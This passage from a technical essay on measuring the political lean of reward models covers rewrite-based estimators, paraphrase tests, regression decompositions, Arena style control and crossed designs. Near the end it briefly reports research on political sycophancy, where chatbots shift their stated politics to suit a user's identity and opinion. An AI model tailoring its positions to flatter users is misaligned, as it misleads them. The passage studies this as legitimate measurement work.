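| Needle exchanges reduce HIV infections. | According to the CDC, needle exchanges reduce HIV infections. | No | No | Yes |
| Congress should repeal the estate tax. | Congress should repeal the death tax. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

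Only the tax rewrite passes. The sentence that mentions the CDC could be true even if needle exchanges did not work, as long as the CDC had said they did.

A factual reward model that scores the hedged sentence about wages higher may be rewarding accuracy, because economists disagree about the effect and "may" is the more accurate wording. To separate accuracy from style, a researcher could add the same hedge to a settled fact, such as that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. A model that tracks accuracy should raise the score of the wage claim and lower the score of the water claim, whereas a fixed bonus for hedging would raise both.

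A rewrite can refer to the same thing as the original and still change the content by adding a presupposition, which is an assumption that remains when the sentence is negated. For example, "restrictions on gun owners" and "the war on gun owners" can refer to the same laws, but "war" also implies an attack. The negated sentence "Congress should not end its war on gun owners" still assumes that there is a war.

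*Framing the Narrative* (2026) measures the effects of vocabulary and built-in premises separately, by asking ten language models political questions worded to favour one side or the other. Changing only the contested terms shifted the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, while changing the premise shifted it by 1.14. Among open-weight models, changing the terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of comparisons. The study measured the models' stated opinions, not scores they gave to texts, so a reward model might react differently.

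Purely grammatical changes come closest to passing all the tests. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) started with 239 policy statements from voting-advice tools. A language model rewrote them, for instance by turning active sentences into passive ones or replacing "request" with "make a request for", and the researchers checked every result by hand. The chat model Gemma 3 4B typically changed its agreement with a statement by 0.63 to 1.23 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the type of rewrite. Random variation between repeated answers accounted for at most 0.42 points. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the shifts were roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points.

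Changing only a statement's grammar can still affect its meaning. One statement said that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. A rewrite beginning "It is the vaccination certificate that" presupposes that they should be able to request something, which is part of what the original argued. Of the rewrites meant to preserve meaning, this type caused the largest shifts in all four models.

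### RATE: comparing a rewrite with a rewrite

Even when a feature passes the tests, a language model asked to change it will usually change other things too. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction for this. The method measures how much a feature raises or lowers a reward model's score, which is the weight $w_k$ in the linear formula for political lean.

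The simplest way to estimate that weight is to subtract the average score of texts that lack the feature from the average score of texts that have it. This comparison goes wrong when the two groups differ in other ways. If negative film reviews also contain more typos, the gap between negative and positive reviews partly reflects the typos.

Comparing each text with a single rewrite of itself avoids that problem. A language model adds the feature to a text that lacks it, or removes it from one that has it, with instructions to change nothing else. But GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos regardless of the instructions, and a reward model may score the rewrite higher just for those corrections.

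RATE therefore has the language model rewrite its own rewrite, returning the feature to its original state. It then compares the two rewritten versions and ignores the score of the original:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(y^{+}) - r(y^{+-}) & \text{if the text lacks the feature} \\ r(y^{-+}) - r(y^{-}) & \text{if the text has it} \end{cases}$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the text after the language model adds the feature, and $y^{+-}$ is the text after the model then removes it. For a text that already has the feature, $y^{-}$ is the version after the model removes it, and $y^{-+}$ is the version after the model puts it back. The estimated effect is the average of $\delta$ over all texts.

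In an invented example, a political statement without a hedge scores 2.0. The language model adds a hedge, and the score rises to 2.6. When the model removes the hedge, the score is 2.5. Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives the hedge an effect of 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6 points, but RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 2.6 − 2.5 = 0.1. The other 0.5 is the difference between two versions that both lack a hedge, so it must come from something else that the rewriting changed.

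The method rests on two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum of two parts, $g$ for the feature and the fixed content, and $h$ for the incidental qualities $\xi$ that rewriting can alter, such as spelling. For a text that starts without the feature, the two estimates are then

$$\text{single rewrite} = g(1) - g(0) + h(\xi_1) - h(\xi_0)$$

$$\text{RATE} = g(1) - g(0) + h(\xi_1) - h(\xi_2)$$

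where $\xi_0$ describes the original, $\xi_1$ the version with the feature added and $\xi_2$ the version with it removed again. The other assumption is that the incidental changes follow the same distribution whether the language model is adding the feature or removing it. In that case $h(\xi_1)$ and $h(\xi_2)$ are equal on average, even if they differ for a particular text, and only the effect of the feature remains. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is then correct on average and becomes more precise as the sample grows.

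The team tested RATE on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review with typos in 30 percent of its words scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again when that version was rewritten to begin with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly gives zero. Over the whole set, the errors of the naive comparison and the single rewrite grew as the team added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

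Another experiment replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects whether a review is positive, so its output should not depend on length. The team selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the naive comparison showed a larger effect of length, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downward, and the RATE estimate did not change.

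On several leading reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reward models' well-known preference for long answers may therefore be mainly a product of naive comparisons. The developers of one model had tried to reduce this preference, among other biases, and by RATE's estimate they achieved less than it first appeared.

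Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to build their test pairs for vagueness, jargon and other features. Nobody appears to have applied RATE to a factual reward model or to matched political statements. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Reber's team spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o, and TwinViews contains 27,710 statements, most of them a single sentence.

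### When the language model softens one side more

Changing a statement's tone without changing its position is harder in political text. In one of the film reviews, GPT-4o made the sentiment positive by changing "the worst movie" to "the best movie", which reverses the reviewer's opinion. The same instruction could turn an objection to subsidies into support for them. A usable rewrite would have to keep the position, such as by changing "subsidies distort the market" to "markets work better without subsidies".

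RATE's errors may also stop cancelling if the language model softens or corrects one side's statements more than the other's. Suppose that it tones down a right-leaning statement a little every time it rewrites it, and that each round raises the score by 0.15. If the statement starts without a hedge, the hedged version has been through one round and the unhedged version through two, so RATE's estimate for hedging is 0.15 too low. If the statement starts with a hedge, the hedged version has been through the extra round, and the estimate is 0.15 too high. When a share $p$ of the statements start with a hedge and each round adds $s$ points, the average error is

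$$s\,(2p - 1)$$

This is zero if half the statements start with a hedge. If only 10 percent do, it is 0.15 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.12. Suppose also that the language model does not soften left-leaning statements, and that hedging has no real effect on the score. RATE would then give 0 for left-leaning statements and −0.12 for right-leaning ones, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the reward model penalises hedging only in right-leaning statements.

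Softening that happened entirely in the first rewrite would not bias the comparison, because both rewritten versions would contain it. The same applies to a change of fact in one of the film reviews. GPT-4o turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend" to make the review begin with a vowel, then wrote "My ex-girlfriend" when it reversed the change. Both versions contain the new fact, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

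Errors can also depend on whether the language model is adding or removing a feature. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language-model judge rated the quality of direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one. Another judge's ratings were 9.44 and 8.43. RATE always subtracts a version with the feature removed from a version with it added, so this kind of error would not cancel even in a balanced sample. For example, if the language model failed to remove the hedge from a fifth of the statements, the estimated effect would be about a fifth too small.

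The assumption that the score is a simple sum can fail as well. A reward model might penalise hedging in angry statements but not in calm ones. Toning down a statement would then change the effect the researcher wants to measure.

No published study seems to have measured how evenly language models rewrite single political statements from the left and the right. Evidence from news summaries is less direct, because summaries also leave things out. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared 13,777 American news articles with summaries from three web browsers. Microsoft Edge reduced the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. The rates for right-leaning and left-leaning articles were about equal for Google Chrome (28 and 30 percent) and Perplexity Comet (19 and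 21 percent).

All three browsers were more even-handed with some kinds of partisanship than with others. These are the shares of articles whose stance towards a party became more neutral in the summary, averaged over the browsers:

| Stance of the article | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the party | 34.9% | 41.2% |
| Critical of the party | 33.3% | 22.6% |

Criticism of Republicans survived much more often than criticism of Democrats, though not necessarily because the browsers are biased. The researchers read 20 of the articles and found that those critical of Republicans tended to be critical throughout, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, and a summary can easily drop a side theme. Whatever the cause, if a language model changes one side's texts more than the other's, the errors in RATE may not cancel.

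### Checks on the rewriting

One precaution is to repeat the experiment with rewriting models from different developers. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised sets of articles with equal shares from the left, centre and right. Smaller Qwen2.5 models produced 44 to 54 percent left-leaning content, while two Gemma 3 models produced 63 and 66 percent right-leaning content. An effect found with both families would be more convincing than one found with either alone, though models can share a bias.

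RATE's data allow another check, because the original and the version rewritten twice should differ only in incidental ways. In the invented example, the score rose from 2.0 to 2.5. If the average rise were 0.5 for both left- and right-leaning statements, this check would show no unequal treatment. If it were 0.2 for the left and 0.8 for the right, either the language model would be changing right-leaning statements more or the reward model would be reacting more strongly to the same changes in them.

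A third round of rewriting could show whether softening accumulates. The language model would put the hedge back in, and the researcher would compare the two hedged versions. If they scored 2.6 and 2.8, each round would be adding about 0.1. Subtracting the 2.5 of the unhedged version between them from their average of 2.7 would give an estimated effect of 0.2, with any steady drift removed. The researcher could also usefully test RATE on a feature that should not matter, such as whether a statement begins with a vowel. The estimated effect should then be zero on both sides.

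Human raters should compare the two versions of each statement and judge whether they make the same claim and how strongly each makes it. The raters should not know which version is the original, which feature the researcher meant to change or what the study is about. Raters from both political sides would be best, because a change that sounds neutral to one side may sound like a concession to the other.

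A language model is a risky substitute for these raters. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), Republicans rated opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC, some with emotive words replaced by milder synonyms. The milder words did not change how trustworthy they found the headlines. When six language models simulated the same participants, the milder words changed the trust ratings from all six. An automatic checker could similarly overestimate how much a change of wording matters to readers.

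Errors need to be counted separately for each side, and it helps to separate what a rewrite omits from what it adds. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) makes this distinction for summaries of debates. Summaries by Claude models included more of what left-of-centre parties had said and attributed more content with poor support to the parties that fared worse. A single error rate could hide such a difference, because dropping a right-leaning argument and inventing a left-leaning one would each count as one error.

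Discarding the bad rewrites can bias the sample. Huang and colleagues could validly rewrite only 122 of their 239 statements to include a phrase like "make a request for". If rewriting failed more often on one political side, the remaining statements would no longer be a fair sample of that side.

The tolerable error depends on the size of the effect. *VoirDire* (2026), which describes a method for combining the verdicts of several language-model judges, proves for its own rewrites that the possible error in the result grows with the ratio of accidental changes to the intended one. An accidental change of 0.05 points hardly matters if the feature's effect is 1 point, but it would be half of the 0.1-point effect in the invented example.

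### Paraphrase controls

A paraphrase control changes the wording in general, rather than one feature, while keeping the meaning, and the researcher checks whether the scores stay the same. The most thorough test of this kind on reward models is *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025). It alters RewardBench's pairs of better and worse answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better.

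A minority of the 28 alterations are paraphrases. One method had Llama 3 70B reword both the question and the answers, and a second translated the text into Spanish and back five times. Of the other alterations, some follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks around an answer. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos or speech recognition errors, and a few apply only to computer code, mathematics or harmful requests.

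All ten leading reward models that the team tested became less accurate. Among the seven that give a single score, the model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 alterations. The table shows results for a reward model that the team itself trained in the standard way. The first two columns of figures give its accuracy before and after the alterations, and the last two give the fall in percentage points.

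| Type of question | Original | All alterations | Fall, all alterations | Fall, paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |

Outside the safety questions, paraphrase did much less damage than the other changes. A fall of 5 to 7 points still means that either the choice between two answers sometimes depended on their wording or the paraphrase had changed their meaning. Wu and colleagues did only a small check of whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

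Because of an annotation artifact, every correct solution in RewardBench's mathematics questions puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats caused one of the larger drops, cutting one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent, so that model had been relying partly on the layout.

Newer reward models did better on a paraphrase test in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of answer pairs in which only one answer meets a particular user's needs. When a language model reworded every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models score answers by their meaning and do not rely on stylistic shortcuts.

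That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The six models' accuracy on the original answers ranged from 59.5 to 68.0 percent. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", got 61 to 65 percent right after training on similar pairs. So style alone can predict the better answer about as well as some of the reward models do, and the study does not report whether this was still true after paraphrasing. The baseline is also uncertain. For one model, accuracy on the original answers in this test was 6.5 points below the average of its main results on the same benchmark, a gap three times as large as the biggest change from paraphrasing.

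Accuracy is also a poor guide to political lean, because paraphrasing can make some right verdicts wrong and some wrong ones right, leaving accuracy unchanged. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations changed the scores drastically but had little effect on accuracy. Tests on political statements should compare the lean before and after paraphrasing and report each side's average score separately.

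### When the paraphrase keeps the register

If a reward model's lean survived paraphrasing, it would be unlikely to depend on particular words, but it could still depend on register. For example, "subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayer money" might become "subsidies warp the market and squander public funds". Most of the important words are different, but the sentence sounds just as accusing. A language model instructed to preserve meaning may well treat that tone as part of the meaning, arguably correctly.

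Paraphrasing therefore needs a feature count before and after. Suppose that right-leaning statements originally contain more negative verbs, such as "distort" and "waste". The result could then mean one of four things:

| | Right-leaning statements are still more negative | Both sides are now equally negative |
|---|---|---|
| **The lean remains** | Negative tone could still be the cause | Negative tone is probably not the main cause |
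| **The lean disappears** | Some other feature of the wording mattered, or the meaning changed | Negative tone could be the cause, if the meaning stayed the same |

An ordinary paraphrase will probably keep the original tone, so if the lean remains, the result is the least informative one in the table. Asking the language model for a neutral tone would be more informative but would bring back the risk that it softens one side's claims more than the other's. Rewriting each side's claims in the other side's full register would be a more demanding test.

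The same limitation applies to paraphrases used in training. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On chat questions, paraphrasing then lowered accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 5.0, but accuracy on the original answers fell from 93.6 to 90.5 percent. If the paraphrases kept the register of the originals, a model could avoid the penalty entirely and still score one register above another.

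## Measuring how much of the lean is style

A rewriting test can show that a reward model gives lower scores to negative verbs, but not how much of the political lean comes from them, because that also depends on how much more often one side uses them. Researchers can estimate this share in two ways. With statistical adjustment, they use existing statements to estimate what the lean would be if both sides wrote alike. In a crossed design, they write each side's position in both sides' styles, and the reward model scores all four versions. Nobody appears to have published either calculation for a reward model trained for factual accuracy.

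### Splitting the gap with a regression

The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition is a standard method in economics for splitting a gap between two groups. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published versions of it in 1973 to measure how much of the pay gap between groups of workers came from differences in things like schooling and experience, and how much was left over. The method also works for political lean, with scores in place of wages and surface features in place of schooling.

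The researcher fits one regression to the left-leaning statements and another to the right-leaning ones. Each regression predicts a statement's score from its surface features, and each has its own intercept $\alpha$ and weights $w_k$. A least-squares regression always passes through the averages of its own group, so subtracting one from the other splits the lean exactly:

$$\text{lean} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^R\left(\bar f_k^{\,L}-\bar f_k^{\,R}\right)}_{\text{explained by features}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_L-\alpha_R)+\sum_k\left(w_k^L-w_k^R\right)\bar f_k^{\,L}}_{\text{remainder}}$$

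The explained part of the gap is how much the right-leaning statements' average score should rise if they had the left-leaning statements' feature counts. The remainder is the gap that would be left.

In an invented example, left-leaning statements score 1.20 on average and right-leaning ones 0.80, so the lean is 0.40. The only stylistic feature counted is negative verbs, which average 0.10 per left-leaning statement and 0.50 per right-leaning one. Each negative verb lowers the score of a right-leaning statement by 0.30. The difference in negative verbs therefore explains −0.30 × (0.10 − 0.50) = 0.12 of the lean, or 30 percent.

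If the researcher instead uses the weights for left-leaning statements, and a negative verb lowers their scores by 0.60 points, the explained part doubles to 0.24, or 60 percent. Both figures are valid, since right-leaning statements would gain 0.12 points by using negative verbs as rarely as left-leaning ones, and left-leaning statements would lose 0.24 by using them as often as right-leaning ones. A study that reports only one figure could make style look half or twice as important as the other figure would.

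With matched pairs, a researcher can also regress the difference in score within each pair on the differences in features:

$$r_{L,i}-r_{R,i}=\delta+\sum_k w_k\left(f_{k,L,i}-f_{k,R,i}\right)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $i$ indexes the pairs, $\varepsilon_i$ is the error for pair $i$, and $\delta$ is the expected lean when both statements have the same feature counts. Any topic effect that shifts both scores equally cancels out.

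### AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot rankings have used this kind of adjustment since 2024, mainly to deal with length. In AlpacaEval, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge tended to prefer long answers, so a chatbot could move up the ranking by being wordy. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's choices. With the baseline's own terms absorbed into the others, it is

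$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}+\psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the chatbot's general advantage, $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term allows for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function flattens large differences, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of three as 0.995. The researchers then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate, which is the same step as reading $\delta$ from the pair regression.

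Before the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9 percent when it was told to be concise to 64.3 percent when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The ranking's correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the adjustment removed more bias than real differences in quality. Political lean has no such outside standard, so nobody could check an adjusted lean in the same way.

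Chatbot Arena adopted its own version in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added four features to the site's Bradley–Terry regression: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. When the regression controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

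The chatbots in the AlpacaEval study are long out of date, but style control is still in use. The site is now called Arena, and its *FAQ* describes style control as a current part of the ranking. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page lists it as the default view of the text ranking in late October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

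Arena has kept changing its list of features. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added two in May 2026 for battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier replies. In August 2025, Arena had switched its ranking of web-search chatbots back to the plain Bradley–Terry model because style affected those votes differently. Weights estimated on one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another, so weights from chatbot answers are not a sound basis for adjusting the scores of political statements.

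### Features nobody counted

In 2025, Arena added the number of emojis and the tone of an answer to its style control, with Gemini 2.0 Flash classifying tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The ranking shifted again, as Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Under the earlier version of style control, the effect of a cheerful tone had counted as substance.

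A decomposition of political lean has the same weakness. The unexplained part includes the effects of content and of every stylistic feature that was not measured. If negation, hedging and length together explained 5 percent of a lean, the other 95 percent could still come from an unmeasured stylistic feature such as register.

A missing feature can also make the explained part too large. Suppose a reward model penalises an accusing tone but not negative verbs themselves. Accusing statements tend to contain negative verbs, so a regression that omits tone will give those verbs a negative weight. One way to catch the error is to change only the verbs in a sample of statements and check whether the scores move as much as the regression predicts.

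### When a feature carries the claim

The opposite mistake is over-adjustment, which removes part of the content along with the style. Li and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes its answer both longer and better. Adjusting for length can then take away some of the credit for quality. Adjusting for tone has the same problem. In Arena's votes, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

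In political statements, negative verbs are often part of the position, as in "subsidies waste taxpayer money". Suppose a reward model deducts 0.5 points from any statement that opposes a government programme, however politely. If 90 percent of right-leaning statements and 10 percent of left-leaning ones oppose a programme, the lean is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.40, and all of it comes from content. If every opposing statement also contains exactly one negative verb and no other statement contains any, the regression gives negative verbs a weight of −0.5 and attributes the full 0.40 to style.

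No amount of data would fix this, because the feature and the position always occur together. Dubois and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure. They cut a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to short length and estimated that the model would win 25.9 percent of the time at equal length, although its actual win rate was 3.7 percent. Penalizing large length weights lowered the estimate to 12.2 percent, still far too high.

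Before adjusting a political lean for style, a researcher should check how many pairs have two statements with equal counts of each stylistic feature. If there are hardly any, the regression has to extrapolate from pairs that differ in style. Computing the lean only on the equal pairs avoids the extrapolation, but a small set of unusually similar statements may not represent the rest.

### What a weak shallow baseline can hide

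Researchers often run a shallow baseline first, such as the naive Bayes test in the 2024 experiment, to see whether the data contain any cues worth adjusting for. If the baseline predicts the label well, the data contain a usable cue, but they may contain one even if it fails.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a classifier given only part of the input can miss a shortcut, using a doctored version of SNLI, the photo-caption dataset. They added one code word to each caption and one to each sentence. Code word A in the caption with B in the sentence meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. They assigned the other combinations so that each code word occurred equally often with all three labels. A classifier that sees only the caption or only the sentence can do no better than chance with these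 code words, while one that sees both can get every answer right without understanding the text.

The original SNLI contains a milder version of the same thing. BERT reached 70.1 percent accuracy from the sentence alone. Adding only the last noun of the caption raised this to 74.6 percent, so with one extra word BERT solved 15 percent of the examples that had looked free of artifacts. For instance, the word "camera" helped BERT recognise "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling.

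Truthfulness datasets could contain cues hidden in the same way. The six-feature classifier that Namjoo and colleagues ran on TruthfulQA uses only the answer, not the question. Suppose an opening "no" signaled a true answer to questions about myths and a false answer to all other questions, and the two cases were equally common. The classifier would give "no" a weight of zero, but a reward model that takes both question and answer as input could rely on it heavily.

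Trying more baselines helps only up to a point. Feng and colleagues note that anyone who could list every possible shortcut would already have a set of rules that solves the task. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of simple classifiers, but BERT still solved it easily.

### Writing each position in both registers

A crossed design doesn't require a list of features, because it changes the whole register at once. Someone writes the left's position and the right's position on a topic in both the left's usual register and the right's. In this invented example, the left register is approving and the right register is accusing:

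| Position | Register | Statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Public investment in clean energy helps communities create good jobs. | 1.20 |
| Left | Right | Cutting clean energy subsidies destroys good jobs. | 1.00 |
| Right | Left | Lower energy subsidies help families keep more of what they earn. | 1.05 |
| Right | Right | Clean energy subsidies waste taxpayers' money. | 0.80 |

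An ordinary test would include only the top and bottom rows and find a lean of 1.20 − 0.80 = 0.40. The middle rows make it possible to split that number. Write $r_{LR}$ for the score of the left's position in the right's register, and so on. Then

$$\text{content}=\tfrac12\big[(r_{LL}-r_{RL})+(r_{LR}-r_{RR})\big]=\tfrac12(0.15+0.20)=0.175$$

$$\text{style}=\tfrac12\big[(r_{LL}-r_{LR})+(r_{RL}-r_{RR})\big]=\tfrac12(0.20+0.25)=0.225$$

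The two always add up to the lean. In this example style accounts for 56 percent of it.

The left register is worth 0.20 points to the left's position and 0.25 to the right's. The difference between those two numbers is the interaction:

$$(r_{LL}-r_{LR})-(r_{RL}-r_{RR})=0.20-0.25=-0.05$$

The share of the lean that comes from style depends slightly on which position a researcher uses to measure the effect of register. It is 50 percent on the left's position and 62.5 percent on the right's. The two figures would be the same if position and register didn't interact. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition has the same ambiguity in its choice of weights.

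The split is misleading when content and style interact strongly. If the left's position in its own register scored 1.20 and the other three versions all scored 0.80, the formulas would give 0.20 for content and 0.20 for style, even though neither has any effect without the other. In that case it would be better to report the four scores instead.

Some interaction is likely because a position sounds odd in the other side's register. If the oddness lowers the scores of both mismatched versions by the same amount, it changes only the interaction and leaves the content and style effects unaffected. If it lowers just one of the scores, it biases the split between content and style. For example, a loss of 0.10 for the right's position in the left's register would add 0.05 to the content effect and subtract 0.05 from the style effect.

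Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used a crossed design to study how chatbots shift their politics to suit a user. They presented 13 language models with 450 political dilemmas and varied separately whether the user gave a political identity and whether the user stated an opinion. The two together generally moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects. Testing only one factor at a time would have missed this interaction, and could miss a similar one between position and register.

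The main difficulty is keeping the position constant when the register changes. In the table, "waste taxpayers' money" is a stronger claim than "help families keep more of what they earn", so part of the 0.25-point difference could come from content. All four versions should also come from the same rewriting process, since rewriting can change the score. A crossed design measures the effect of the register as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of negative verbs, sweeping words and other features.

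### A protocol for telling the explanations apart

The content effect in a crossed design could come from factual accuracy, inherited opinions or a learned association between truth and one political side. To distinguish these, the researcher needs several sets of texts and should score and report each set separately.

**Political claims of known truth.** A reward model that responds only to truth will still show a lean if one side's test statements are true more often. Say true claims score one point higher than false ones. If 60 percent of the left-leaning claims are true and 40 percent of the right-leaning ones, the lean is 0.20 without any political preference. The set therefore needs equal numbers of true and false claims that favour each side, preferably in nearly the same words:

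| | Favourable to Democrats | Favourable to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| True | US unemployment fell between 2009 and 2016 under Barack Obama. | US unemployment fell between 2017 and 2019 under Donald Trump. |
| False | US unemployment fell below 2 percent by 2016 under Barack Obama. | US unemployment fell below 2 percent by 2019 under Donald Trump. |

The claims from each side should also be about equally hard to classify as true or false. If true claims are easier for a model to classify on one side, they will score higher for that reason, so the study should report accuracy for each side.

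**Value statements** are recommendations with no factual reasons attached, such as "Paid family leave should be mandatory". A crossed design on this set gives the cleanest estimate of how the model responds to the positions themselves.

One test is to compare the left and right registers on neutral topics, with pairs such as "A sharp knife makes cooking easier" and "A blunt knife ruins good ingredients." If the left register still scores higher, the style effect doesn't depend on political content. If it scores higher only in political texts, the rewriting may have changed the political claims, or the model may respond to register only when the subject is political.

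*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots and international conflicts, shows why such controls are useful. It builds on the argument by Bang and others (2024) that political bias often lies in how a model says something rather than in what it says. The researchers described the same violation of international law twice, with the two countries' roles reversed, and a language-model judge rated how differently a chatbot treated the two versions, from 0 to 15. Pairs of fictional countries and uncontroversial pairs such as France and Germany served as controls. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

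The controls were needed because chatbots are inconsistent even when the countries stay the same. Rewording only the opening sentence of the prompt produced substantial differences, and swapping the countries increased them by 1.24 points. The equivalent control for a reward model is a paraphrase that keeps the same register.

The test should cover factual reward models built from at least two base models, and versions of them trained the same way on shuffled truth labels. It should also vary the prompt that comes before each statement. *Navigating the digital spectrum* measured the politics of eight chat models in 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other settings, and the settings significantly affected the results.

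Adding language-model judges would show whether the effects extend beyond conventional reward models, but a judge can score balanced text as partisan. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had three judges rate a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The balanced text averaged 15.5, which is left of neutral. A crossed design avoids this problem because it uses only differences between scores.

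Studies should therefore also measure how well evaluators agree on differences in lean. The three judges used by Fu and colleagues agreed closely on how far left or right the models initially leaned, with correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less on how far the models shifted when a user gave both an identity and an opinion, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.76.

The topic pair should be the unit of analysis, because its four versions share most of their content and are not independent observations. Each pair should give one style effect and one content effect, and the confidence interval should be calculated from the spread of those effects across pairs. Suppose 400 pairs have an average style effect of 0.225 with a standard deviation of 0.90. The standard error is 0.90/√400 = 0.045, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14 to 0.31.

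Near-duplicates can make that interval much too narrow. If the 400 pairs were 40 pairs with ten almost identical copies of each, the standard error would be about 0.14 and the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.50, which includes zero. Resampling whole groups of related pairs corrects for this. Abboud and colleagues did so with their 61 scenario templates, drawing 10,000 random samples of templates to calculate each interval. Running more reward models on the same statements would not help, because it adds no information about other statements.

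A reward model that ignored political statements would have no lean, so a low lean is good only if the model can still tell true claims from false ones. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with chatbots in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They gave each model matching requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects and scored the balance of its rhetoric separately from its helpfulness. A chatbot that fills every answer with caveats scores well on balance and badly on helpfulness, while one that argues whatever the user wants does the reverse. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 percent on balance and 76.3 percent on helpfulness.

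The main explanations predict different patterns of scores across these sets. "Left" means a clear advantage for the left's side or register, and "none" means an effect close to zero with a narrow interval. The last column of results compares claims with the same truth value and register.

| Register effect, neutral topics | Register effect, political texts | Content effect, value statements | Gap between sides, balanced claims | Explanation supported |
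|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | None | None | Stylistic shortcut |
| None | Left | None | None | Register matters only in politics, or the rewriting changed the claims |
| None | None | None | None, but a lean appears when one side has more true claims | Factual content |
| None | None | Left | Left | Inherited opinions, or an association between truth and the left |
| Left | Left | Left | Left | A mixture, with the sizes of the effects giving the shares |

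The shuffled-label models help separate the two explanations that share a row. If their scores favour the left's positions as strongly as the properly trained models' scores do, the lean probably came from the base model. If the lean appears only after training on correct labels, learning to recognise truth must have produced or strengthened it. The same comparison applies to the register effect, which could also come from pretraining.

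## Removing a cue and checking whether the lean falls

If a reward model leans left partly because it relies on a surface cue, removing the cue should change its lean. Removal is therefore both a possible remedy and a test of the stylistic hypothesis. A developer can take the cue out of the training data, add examples that offset it, or edit the trained model. Researchers have tried all three methods on cues such as length, formatting and hedging, with some success. However, no published study appears to have checked whether removing a cue reduces a factual reward model's political lean.

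### Re-weighting and pruning truthfulness datasets

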